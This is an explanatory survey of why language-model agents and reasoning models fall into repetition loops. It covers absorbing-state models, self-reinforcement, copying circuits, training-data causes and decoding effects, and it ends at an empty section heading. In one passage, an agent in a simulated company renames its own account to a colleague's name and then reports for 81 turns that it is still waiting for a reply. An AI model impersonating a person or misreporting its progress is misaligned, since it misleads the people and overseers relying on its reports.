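# Repetition loops and absorbing failure states in language-model agent runs

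## Agents, loops and absorbing states: the basic ideas

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Agents write software, search the web and operate other programs, and one attempt at a task, called a run, can take hundreds of steps. On long tasks, agents sometimes enter a loop, where they stop making progress and repeat the same sentence, command or failed attempt. How much damage loops do to long runs depends largely on whether agents get out of them. In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a process never leaves once it enters, and much of the discussion of loops is about how well that term fits them.

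*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a loop. An agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and got back the coordinates 3,0. It did some other useful work, then ran the same search twice more with the same result. The result could not change until the agent marked that server as visited. It did so later in the run, and the loop ended.

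Every call was valid and every answer was correct, but the last two searches gave the agent no new information.

### The agent cycle

At each step, the model receives a text, called the context, that contains the task, a description of the available tools and the record of earlier steps. It responds with an action, usually a tool call, which is a request such as running a command or a search. A surrounding program, the harness, executes the call and adds both the call and its result (the observation) to the context. The model then reads the longer context and chooses its next action. Apart from any notes it has saved in files, its only memory of the run is the current context.

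The harness also controls when a run ends. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the limit was 30 model turns. When the record grows too long, many harnesses replace its older parts with a summary, which is called context compression. In the server example, the harness had already summarised 13 earlier turns.

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the decoding method picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At temperature 0.5, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes roughly 69–31. At temperature 1 the split is unchanged, and as T approaches zero, sampling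 becomes greedy decoding.

The server agent used greedy decoding, so the same context would have produced the same action every time, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware. This doesn't fully explain the loop, because the context normally changes from one step to the next. After a third identical search, it contains three copies of the search, and to continue the loop the model has to choose the same call again, whether despite those copies or because of them. Adding randomness is not an obvious cure. When Chen and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, their agent looped slightly more often.

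### Three kinds of loop

In the simplest kind of loop, the model repeats a sentence over and over within a single output. No tool runs between repetitions, so no outside input can interrupt them. The loop ends when the model writes something else or the output reaches a length limit.

Tool calls can also repeat across steps, as in the server example. Here observations do arrive between one repetition and the next, but they bring nothing new. Researchers draw the line for this kind of loop in quite different places:

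- Chen and colleagues count a step as a repeat if the same call, with the same arguments, returned an identical observation anywhere earlier in the run. One such step makes the whole run a looping run.
- *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a study of how to test agents, requires the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more turns in a row. Its rule does not mention the observation.
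- OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a detector for stuck agents. By Chen and colleagues' account, it needs four identical pairs of action and observation in succession.

The server run counts as a loop only under the rule of Chen and colleagues, because the agent did other work between the first search and the remaining two. Looping rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the rules match. Rules about consecutive calls also miss an agent that alternates between two calls, and no rule about exact calls will catch an agent that keeps returning to a failed plan in new words. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* treats that last behaviour separately, as "stagnant reasoning". For one of its models, 55.3% of samples had stagnant reasoning and 28.9% had repeated calls, so a rule that counts only exact repeats can miss many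 cases.

In a retry cycle, a step fails and is attempted again repeatedly. The model may choose to retry, as in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies small agents that repeat a call they have just seen fail. The software around the model can also cause the repetition. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for code paths in agent programs that can run without limit. They found a planner that asks the model for a plan inside a "while not success" loop. If the plan is malformed, the program sends the same request again, with no cap on retries, time or tokens. Such a program can loop even when the model is not prone to repetition and writes a different bad plan each time.

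These kinds of repetition overlap, because an agent that reruns a failing command is both repeating a tool call and retrying. They are still worth distinguishing because their causes differ. The repetition can come from token probabilities within one output, the model's response to the record of its earlier steps, or a program's control flow. A retry cap in the planner's code would end the planner's cycle, but it wouldn't stop a model from writing the same sentence forty times.

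### When repetition is useful

An agent waiting for a long software build should check whether it has finished by running exactly the same command at intervals, which engineers call polling. Repeating a call also makes sense when the agent has changed something and wants to check the result. In Chen and colleagues' runs, about three in ten repeated calls returned something new, and their rule rightly excludes those calls.

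The rule works less well when an agent is waiting. If the agent polls a running build twice and gets "still running" both times, the polls match exactly, so the second would count as a loop although the agent is behaving sensibly. A timestamp in the output would hide a real loop, because no two observations would be identical. Loosening the rule to include near-identical calls could count ordinary exploration as a loop. With the full record in the context, Chen and colleagues' agent made such calls more often in the tasks it solved than in those it failed, which suggests that many of them were exploration.

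Polling differs from a loop in that something is under way that could change the answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. This was a loop because the question had never reached Turner, but a harness that compared only calls and observations would have had trouble distinguishing it from waiting for a slow reply.

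### Absorbing and near-absorbing states

A Markov chain is a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. In the textbook definition, as in LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a state is absorbing if the process cannot leave it. If the process can reach an absorbing state from every state, all the non-absorbing states are transient.

The simplest model of an agent run has three states: working, stuck in a loop, and finished (with a right or wrong answer). In the table, the entry rate a is the chance per step that a working agent falls into a loop, the escape rate r is the chance per step that a stuck agent gets out, and f is the chance per step that a working agent finishes.

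| From | To working | To stuck | To finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 − a − f | a | f |
| Stuck | r | 1 − r | 0 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Finished" is absorbing by construction. "Stuck" is absorbing only if r is zero, in which case an agent that enters a loop never leaves it. If r is even slightly above zero, "stuck" is transient, and if f is also above zero, a standard theorem guarantees that the agent eventually finishes, given unlimited steps.

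Real runs have a limited number of steps. If an agent has probability r of escaping a loop at each step, the chance that it is still in the loop after k steps is (1 − r)^k, and the average stay is 1/r steps. At an escape rate of 1% per step, an agent with 30 steps left has about a 74% chance of staying in its loop until the run ends, while one with 1,000 steps left will almost certainly get out at some point. A state is near-absorbing if an agent can leave it, but so rarely that most runs end first. Whether a loop is near-absorbing therefore depends on the step budget as well as the escape rate. Wang and colleagues treat loops this way in their three-state model, where a looping run is in a contaminated state that it rarely leaves and only outright failure is permanent.

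A single run cannot show which of the two it is. The agent that waited for Alex Turner was still stuck after 81 turns, which fits an absorbing state, but an agent with a 2% chance of getting out at each turn would also still be stuck about one time in five. Estimating r requires many loops, including the ones that ended.

A deeper difficulty with the three-state picture is defining "the same state". The model's next action depends on its whole context, and the result of that action depends on the environment, including the files, the running programs and the other people in the chat. The agent's state includes all of this. As long as the harness only adds to the record, the state never recurs exactly, since each step makes the context longer. "Stuck" is therefore a label for many different states in which the agent keeps doing the same thing. The escape rate need not be the same in all of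 them. It may well be lower after the tenth repetition than after the second, in which case the three-state picture is not strictly a Markov chain, because the chance of leaving depends on how long the agent has been stuck.

Exact recurrence is possible when the harness rewrites the record. Chen and colleagues point out that compression can turn two different histories into the same context. In the rather special case where this happens, the environment has also returned to its earlier state, and the model decodes greedily, the agent will repeat the same path until the harness stops it. This would be an absorbing loop in the full sense (strictly an absorbing cycle, since the agent may pass through several states before returning to the first).

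A Markov chain fitted to recorded runs can miss an absorbing loop. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) sorts the steps of a run under labels such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", counts how often one follows another, and treats success and failure as the only absorbing states. It assumes that a run eventually leaves every other state. It also adds one to every count before computing the probabilities, so the estimated chance of finishing from any label is never zero. Both choices are reasonable for estimating reliability, but they mean that an absorbing loop cannot show up in the fitted chain unless someone has already labelled it a failure. To check whether history matters, the method compares the chain with one that also uses the previous state. This check worked on simulated data built with that dependence. A loop whose escape rate changes slowly over twenty repetitions is a harder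 case, and the paper leaves raw runs from two standard agent benchmarks for future work.

### The independent-error model

The usual way to reason about long runs ignores states altogether. It supposes that a task takes n steps, that each fails with probability e whatever happened before, and that the run succeeds only if every step does. The chances then multiply, and the probability of success is

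(1 − e)^n.

With 99% reliability per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. Wang and colleagues note that at this reliability the chance of a run without errors falls below one half at 69 steps. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a short proof, which consists mostly of multiplying the per-step probabilities.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) states two assumptions behind the formula, that errors are independent and that the error rate is the same at every step. A loop violates the first because once an agent has begun to repeat itself, one wasted step makes another much more likely. It violates the second because some runs are already stuck by the later steps, so the error rate there differs from the rate at early steps.

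The formula can also be too pessimistic. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* calls it an upper bound, arguing that an error that makes the next step harder can only lower the success rate. Wang and colleagues hold that dependence between steps can push the true success rate well above or below the formula's result, and they are right if e is the average error rate over all steps. Suppose one run in 100 fails at every step and the other 99 are flawless. The average error rate is still 1%, but 99% of the runs succeed.

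## Why repeated text becomes more probable

When a model repeats a sentence within a single output, the copies differ only in the text that precedes them. Each copy tends to make the next one more probable, an effect researchers call self-reinforcement.

### Self-reinforcement

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including long phrases and phrases chosen at random.

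Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect more systematically. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, gave it texts in which they had repeated one sentence 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For the text "I love oranges. I love", for example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" with its probability after a single "I love". They tracked three quantities for the n-th repetition:

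- TP, the average token probability, is the mean probability of the tokens in that copy.
- IP, the rate of increased probability, is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were in the original sentence.
- WR, the winner rate, is the share of tokens that are more probable than in the original and are also the model's top choice at that point. Greedy decoding would pick exactly these tokens, so at a WR of 100% it would reproduce the whole sentence.

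After a single repetition, IP was above 90%. All three quantities then rose almost without interruption until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens. Even the random strings became more probable with repetition, so the effect doesn't depend on the text making sense. Sentences that were probable to begin with rose faster and levelled off higher.

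This last result helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops. Greedy decoding produces high-probability sentences, which reinforce themselves most strongly. Suppose the model has written such a sentence and starts the next one with the same words. Those words match the earlier copy, so the token that came next in that copy becomes more probable. If the model picks it, the match grows longer and the following token becomes more probable too. If this continues to the end of the sentence, the context contains two copies, and a third is more likely than the second was.

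Xu and colleagues inserted the copies by hand, so their experiment is better evidence of what keeps a loop going than of how one starts. They also checked a loop that their model had written by itself, about the location of a lunar crater, and found the same rise in probability.

They also reversed the effect by fine-tuning the model on artificially repeated sentences, with a target that halved each token's probability from one copy to the next. Afterwards, TP, IP and WR fell quickly as the copies accumulated, and the share of duplicate sentences in greedy output dropped from 14.5% to 2.85%. Models therefore seem to learn self-reinforcement, and the architecture does not make it inevitable.

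### Copying circuits

Xu and colleagues left open why a model raises the probability of repeated tokens. Induction heads are probably part of the answer. They are a type of attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier place where the current token occurred and raises the probability of the token that followed it there. This helps the model reuse a name or follow a pattern set by examples in the prompt. An agent needs to copy file names and error messages accurately, but the same ability may also lead it to copy a failed tool call.

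Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested this in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* by switching off components of LLaMA-3.1-8B. To find the induction heads, they fed the model repeated strings of random tokens and picked the heads that attended most to the matching place in an earlier copy. They identified "repetition neurons" as those whose activity rose most from the 30 tokens before a loop began to the 30 tokens after. Then, in 100 greedy outputs that contained loops, they switched off either the heads or the neurons at the point where the repetition started.

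Switching off the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced repetition. Switching off repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced it by up to 40%. Both also seriously impaired the model on tasks where it had to recognise a pattern such as XHXH from ten examples. Recall fell by 53 to 77 percentage points without the induction heads and by 38 to 68 points without the late neurons. Repetition neurons in the middle layers were a better target, since switching them off reduced repetition and lowered recall by at most 7 points.

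Doan and colleagues suggest that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate neurons that promote further repetition. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Switching off induction heads reduced repetition, but switching off random heads also reduced it somewhat, and switching off a larger share of the induction heads brought some of it back. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that induction heads and repetition neurons peak in the same layers in Gemma-2B, but did not find a strong alignment in Pythia or LLaMA.

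Work from 2026 suggests that there is no single repetition circuit:

- *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identified internal features whose activity jumps when endless repetition begins. Amplifying them made normal outputs repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition. The same features were also active in legitimate repetition, so the developers chose not to suppress them during training.
- *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) studied repetition that an attacker induces on purpose. Its signals appeared in layers 0 to 3, far from the late neurons that mattered most in LLaMA.
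- *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates loops in which induction heads dominate the output from a cruder failure, in which attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks.

The most direct test is by Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who studied Google's Gemma 4 models in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*. These models often loop when asked for long factual lists. In the smallest model, reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed all 13 loops from the 128 outputs used to choose the edit. On 96 new outputs, loops fell only from 6 to 4, and three of those four had not occurred before the edit. Larger edits did better, and across four models the best edits cut loops on new outputs from 46 to 12 out of 384. But the neurons ranked as most important varied widely between looping outputs, even for the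 same prompt. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that their edits can suppress particular loops but do not identify a universal loop circuit.

### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (*Repetition In Repetition Out*, 2023) look for the cause in the training text. Their main measure, rep-2, is the share of two-word sequences in a text that duplicate another in the same text. They sorted each of five datasets by rep-2, cut it into six parts of equal length and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. The models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

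A correlation like this could reflect some other property of repetitive text, so Li and colleagues also intervened in training. Their method, repetition dropout, randomly hides repeated word sequences from the model's attention, so it must predict the next word without them. At a dropout rate of 60%, the rep-2 of greedy output fell from 47.05% to 9.78%, compared with 3.56% for human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered rep-2 only to 38.33%, so most of the reduction came from hiding repetitions in particular.

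The treated model was worse at predicting real text, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.98 to 28.26. Human writers reuse names and topic words, so a model that learns to expect them again makes better predictions. When Li and colleagues hid earlier mentions of topic words from an ordinary GPT-2, the probability it gave to later mentions dropped noticeably.

Li and colleagues present their explanation as the more fundamental one and call self-reinforcement a by-product of learning from repetitive text. The two accounts are compatible because one concerns training and the other concerns generation. Training on text in which words recur teaches a model to copy. When the model later generates text, it also copies from its own output, and each copy makes another more probable. The random strings are consistent with this explanation, since a model that raises the probability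 of a repeated nonsense string must have learned a general rule about copying.

Studies differ on how well one remedy works. Xu and colleagues reported that their penalty on repetition halved the share of duplicate four-word sequences, from 44.2% to 22.0%. When Li and colleagues tried the same method in their own experiments, the share fell only from 32.64% to 28.34%.

Training data is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started 17 published models from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token, showing each model only the last two. In the four Pythia models, between 37% and 80% of starts ended with a single token repeating forever. In three GPT-Neo models, at most 5% did, although both families were trained on the same collection of text. Most of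 these models tended to reach the line-break token, but only the Pythia models kept repeating it. Unlike in normal use, the models had no prompt and almost no context, and Vera Zúñiga notes that such a comparison cannot refute a training experiment. Still, it suggests that two models can learn from the same repetitions and differ in how readily they get stuck.

### Loops in recent small models

Much of this evidence comes from old models, and Li and colleagues found that larger models repeat themselves less, but repetition still occurs, at least in small open-weight models. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) had models transcribe 496 document pages in Brazilian Portuguese, with a context limit of 8,192 tokens. They counted an output as degenerate if it contained repeated passages and reached the output limit. The rate was 5.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 21.98% for DeepSeek-OCR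 and 33.96% for gemma-3-4b. It was 1.41% for olmOCR-2-7B, which specialises in transcription, so the rate depends heavily on how well a model suits the task.

By this definition, every counted loop lasted until the output was cut off. The figures show that such loops are common in some models, but they can't be used to estimate an escape rate because they exclude loops that ended earlier.

### Leaving a text loop

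Researchers often describe text loops as traps. *LoopGuard* (2026) calls them difficult to escape, and *Circular Reasoning* (2026) calls loops in reasoning models "nearly inescapable". Whether a loop is strictly absorbing depends largely on how the program picks tokens.

With greedy decoding, a model that sees only a fixed number of recent tokens must end in a cycle if its output never stops. There are finitely many distinct tokens, so there are finitely many possible contexts, and endless output must eventually repeat one. Greedy decoding always picks the same next token for the same context, so the model then repeats the same text forever. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves this and presents looping as a direct consequence.

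The proof is sound, but it doesn't account for the short loops seen in practice. It only guarantees that the cycle is no longer than the number of possible contexts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, that number is around 10^4,700, so a model could satisfy the theorem without repeating itself in any text of practical length. In tests by Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-2's loops appeared within 200 tokens, after prompts of at most 40. GPT-2's window holds 1,024 tokens, so the context was still growing and could not have recurred. Self-reinforcement explains these loops.

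The finite-context argument applies if the loop continues until copies of one phrase fill the whole context window. Each further round then returns the model to exactly the same context. If greedy decoding completes one such round, it will complete every later one, so the loop is absorbing until something outside the model stops it.

Random sampling from the full distribution, however, can leave any loop at any token. This is because the standard formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, as Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. Similarly, *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) shows that a model with a finite context window has a single stationary (long-run) distribution, which would be impossible if it had several separate loops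 that it could never leave.

A small difference in token probabilities can determine how long a model takes to escape a loop, and therefore whether the loop is near-absorbing. If the loop repeats a 20-token phrase and each token has probability 0.999, the model completes the phrase with probability 0.999^20, or about 98%, so the loop lasts about 50 rounds on average, or 1,000 tokens. If each token has probability 0.9999, the loop lasts about 500 rounds, or 10,000 tokens. With 8,192 tokens left to write, the first loop would almost never last to the end, while the second would do so about 44% of the time.

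Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. If a single alternative holds the remaining 0.001 of the probability, a temperature of 0.7 raises the repeated token's probability from 0.999 to about 0.99995. The average loop then grows from 50 rounds to about 960.

Some sampling rules can make a repetition loop impossible to leave. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.95, a token with probability 0.96 fills the set by itself and is certain to be chosen. If every token in a repeated phrase has a probability above 0.95, the model cannot leave the loop as long as the probabilities stay there. If any of them falls below 0.95, the set at that step includes at least one other token, so the model can leave the loop.

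Welleck and colleagues prove a more general result about decoding rules that exclude some tokens at every step, such as greedy decoding, top-p sampling and top-k sampling (drawing from the k most probable tokens). They construct a network that always ranks the end-of-text token last, so it writes forever under any of these rules. This proves only that endless output is possible, not that it is common, and the output need not be a loop. To prevent endless output, they keep the end-of-text token available at every step.

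In spite of this, top-p sampling produced very few loops in GPT-2. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and counted those that ended with a phrase repeated at least three times:

| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 0.22% |
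| Human writers | 0.28% |

Top-p sampling probably makes loops less likely to start. In ordinary prose, several tokens are usually plausible, so sampling tends to break up a repetition before many copies accumulate. Xu and colleagues add that sampled sentences reinforce themselves less because they are less probable than greedy ones. But once a loop is well established, top-p sampling can make it impossible to leave.

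Sampling does not always prevent Gemma 4 models from entering loops. Lazaridis and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p cut-off of 0.95, and 7 of 8 outputs looped for the worst combination of model and prompt. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 entries right and then gave "Volans" for all the rest. If the software applies the temperature before the cut-off, as is usual, a token needs an original probability of only about 0.89 to become the sole candidate. This may partly explain why such loops persist under sampling.

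A repetition penalty makes repeated text less probable by lowering the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a penalty of 1.15 reduced loops in several cases. At 1.30, one of the models could no longer write a working Rust program, because code has to reuse the same commands. It invented commands to replace the penalised ones, and 22 of 30 attempts ran to the length limit.

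In the 50-round and 500-round figures, any departure from the phrase also counts as an escape. But the old copies are still in the context after one unexpected token, and the model may start repeating them again. Some evidence suggests that it often recovers. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models prompted with repetitive text went on to write good text when they sampled from the full distribution. They argue that a sampled token can change the sentence's structure so that it no longer matches the earlier copies, which removes the boost from copying.

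## How training leaves models prone to loops

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces the start of many loops to errors in learning, meaning differences between the probabilities in the training data and those the model learned. Self-reinforcement keeps a loop going, but it doesn't explain why a model that was working sensibly starts to repeat itself.

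Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, often loop at low temperatures. Most of their developers recommend a fairly high temperature for that reason.

### Which models loop, and on which problems

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They drew 20 responses per problem from each model at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1. A response counted as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. The rule is deliberately strict, because when they tried 10-token sequences and 10 appearances, nearly all the extra responses they inspected were false alarms, such as solutions that had good reason to repeat a formula.

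All nine models looped at temperature 0, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. Three comparisons at temperature 0 stand out:

| What differs | Higher looping rate | Lower looping rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 1.5B: 76% | 32B: 37% |
| Student and teacher | OpenThinker3-1.5B: 30% | QwQ-32B: 4% |
| Difficulty of the problem (OpenThinker3-1.5B) | Hard: 51% | Easy: 13% |

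The comparison between student and teacher is the most informative. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) trains on text written by a larger one (the teacher). A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. The gap between 4% and 30% therefore suggests that the student learned them imperfectly.

The result on difficulty fits this account, but Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck announcing that they were about to present it, a stage they reached more often when the problem was easy.

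Some ordinary chat models rarely looped on these problems, but the reasoning models built from them looped often. Pipis and colleagues suggest that models trained on reasoning traces learn circular moves, such as restating a fact or rechecking a step, which are rarer in other training text.

### When the useful step is hard to learn

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training data usually continue with a useful step but sometimes restate a known fact. Restating a fact is easy at any point, but the right useful step depends on the details of the problem. Pipis and colleagues show that a model that cannot identify the right step may restate the fact instead, even though useful steps are more common in the training data.

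Their Proposition 3.1 makes this precise. There are n equally common types of context. In contexts of type i, the training data take a "hard" action aᵢ with probability 1 − p and an "easy" action a₀ with probability p. The hard action is different for each type, but the easy action is always the same. Now take a learner that cannot tell the types apart and must use the same probabilities in all of them. The probabilities that best fit the training data are then

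- p for the easy action, and
- (1 − p)/n for each hard action.

The proof minimises the learner's average loss, −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σ log qᵢ, where q₀ is the probability it gives the easy action and qᵢ the probability it gives hard action i. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the loss is lowest when each equals its weight in the loss, so q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. A learner that ignores the context therefore does best by matching the overall frequency of each action.

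With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the right hard action appears 70% of the time in the training data and the easy one 30% of the time, in every context. The learner assigns a probability of 0.3 to the easy action and 0.14 to each hard one. Greedy decoding therefore always picks the easy action, even though the hard actions have a combined probability of 0.7. The easy action wins whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which for p = 0.3 means three or more hard actions.

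If the easy action is also circular, it returns the model to a decision it has already faced, and the model makes the same choice again. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. Complete confusion between the hard actions is an extreme case, but partial confusion should shift the probabilities in the same direction.

They tested the idea on an artificial task in which they could identify exactly which moves were circular. The model gets a shuffled list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, a start node and a goal. The start leads to a central node, called the root. Five separate paths lead out from the root, and the goal is at the end of one of them. In the training examples, a walker moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

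Only the root is difficult, because every other node has one way forward. Choosing correctly there requires working out which path ends at the goal, and earlier research showed that models trained to predict the next token struggle to learn this. The proposition then predicts a probability of 0.14 for each path and 0.3 for the jump back.

Pipis and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter model from scratch on two million such examples. With greedy decoding, it often moved back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, while picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. When they shortened the paths, the model could learn the choice at the root, and it was almost always right and did not loop.

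Reducing the size of the model brought the loops back on this easier graph. With greedy decoding, the original 12-layer model never returned from the root to the start. A 2-layer model did so about 10 times per walk and a 1-layer model about 53 times. This supports the view that small models loop more because they have learned less accurately. (Older copies of the paper give different figures for the graph experiments. Pipis and colleagues retrained the models after a reader spotted an error in how their code handled padding, and their main conclusions did not change.)

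The graph also shows that the record of a run matters. If the model's choice depended only on the current node, the greedy loop between start and root would be absorbing. But its choice depends on the whole walk so far, and some of its greedy walks eventually left the root.

### When small errors recur

Loops can also arise when nothing is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, the walker picks one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. The model only has to learn to give each path a probability of 0.2.

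The model learned this with small errors that were similar from one visit to the next. A path slightly ahead on the first visit to the root tended to stay slightly ahead on later visits. Greedy decoding always picks the leading path, even when the lead is slight, so the model kept going down the same wrong path. On average it entered its most-visited path about 12 times per walk, and it found the goal in only 44% of tests.

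To test whether the model was simply copying its earlier choice, Pipis and colleagues also tracked the second most probable path, which greedy decoding does not take. Between one visit to the root and the next, the top-ranked path stayed the same 80% of the time and the second-ranked path 60% of the time. The persistence of the second-ranked path suggests that copying does not fully explain the repetition.

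This mechanism resembles a loop in a real model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. Unlike a model that keeps restating one fact, it worked through new steps on each attempt before reaching the same contradiction.

Changing the training walks to slightly favour paths the walker had not yet tried stopped the loops in the artificial version. The greedy model then never entered the same path twice and always found the goal.

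The two mechanisms can also combine. In a graph with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. Suppose the model cannot distinguish the correct path but can identify a wrong one that it has already tried. It should give that path 0.125 and spread the remaining 0.875 over the other nine, or about 0.097 each. The path that has just failed is then the most probable choice. The trained model looped heavily, with about 17 visits to its most-visited path and 15% accuracy under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues offer the calculation only as a possible explanation. If it is right, a failed action can become the most probable one because it is the only option the model can identify from the record.

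### Letting the teacher continue

Pipis and colleagues tested whether OpenThinker3-1.5B loops because it has learned too little. They cut off its reasoning at three points and gave the text to its teacher, QwQ-32B. If too little learning is the cause, the better-trained teacher should be able to continue from the same text without looping.

The first point came from a problem about pairing letters into words, just before the student began endlessly repeating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. All five of the student's new greedy continuations looped, while none of the teacher's five did, although some miscounted and got the wrong answer. The second point was the contradiction in the divisibility problem. There the teacher found the mistake at once and solved the problem every time. The student repeated itself two or three more times before finding the mistake, then got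 stuck again later.

The third point was inside that later loop, where the student kept listing the same sums. This time the teacher looped too, in all five greedy continuations.

Pipis and colleagues also sampled 50 continuations from each model at each of two temperatures and asked another model, GPT-5, to judge whether each one made progress:

| Where the text was cut | Temperature | Student | Teacher |
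|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop about letter order | 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| At the contradiction | 0.7 | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Inside the final loop | 0.7 | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

The first two points support the idea that the student had learned too little. The third suggests that the text can also keep a model in a loop, since by then it contained several rounds of the student's confused reasoning. The third point also shows how much an escape rate depends on decoding, because from the same text the student never got out with greedy decoding but made progress in more than half of its samples at temperature 1. These tests cover only two problems and one pair of models, so they are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for measuring it.

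### Why temperature is only a partial remedy

In the star graph, lowering the temperature makes the model less likely to leave the root. At temperature 1, a model that has learned a probability of 0.3 for the jump back and 0.14 for each of the five paths leaves on 70% of visits. At 0.2, sampling raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales, so the jump back gets about 90% and the model leaves on about 10% of visits, and at 0 it never leaves.

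By this calculation, the model should return to the start about nine times per walk at a temperature of 0.2. The measured average was lower, at 6.16, probably because the model became less likely to jump back as the walk went on.

A higher temperature does not help the model identify the right path, however. Even at temperature 1, the model gives the correct path about the same probability as each wrong one, so in the basic task it stopped looping but found the goal only about as often as it would by chance. Pipis and colleagues also trained a version on walks that sometimes explored wrong paths, so that the model learned to try others. At temperature 1, this version reached the goal in 72% of tests, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

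In the task where all five paths were equally good choices, raising the temperature worked much better. The learned probabilities were already nearly right, and at temperature 1 the model's walks were as short as a perfect learner's. The benefit therefore depends on how large the errors in the learned probabilities are. Real models show signs of large errors, since the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures, even after most of the looping had stopped.

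Sampling also seems to leave many loops of ideas in place. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted the failed attempts on AIME 2025 problems in which the model repeatedly resumed from a line of reasoning it had already found to be wrong. For a 1.5B model, the share was 83% with greedy decoding and 48% with top-p sampling. For a 7B model, it fell from 52% to 38%. The rates across all attempts would be lower, because these exclude successful ones.

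Even a very small amount of looping text in the training data can make a model less likely to escape a loop the longer it continues. This self-reinforcement can make temperature less effective at breaking loops. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the root. The model's early choices barely changed, but once it had begun to loop, its probability of jumping back rose towards 1 with each round. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns rose from 6.16 to 33.52 and accuracy halved.

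### Repeated ideas before repeated words

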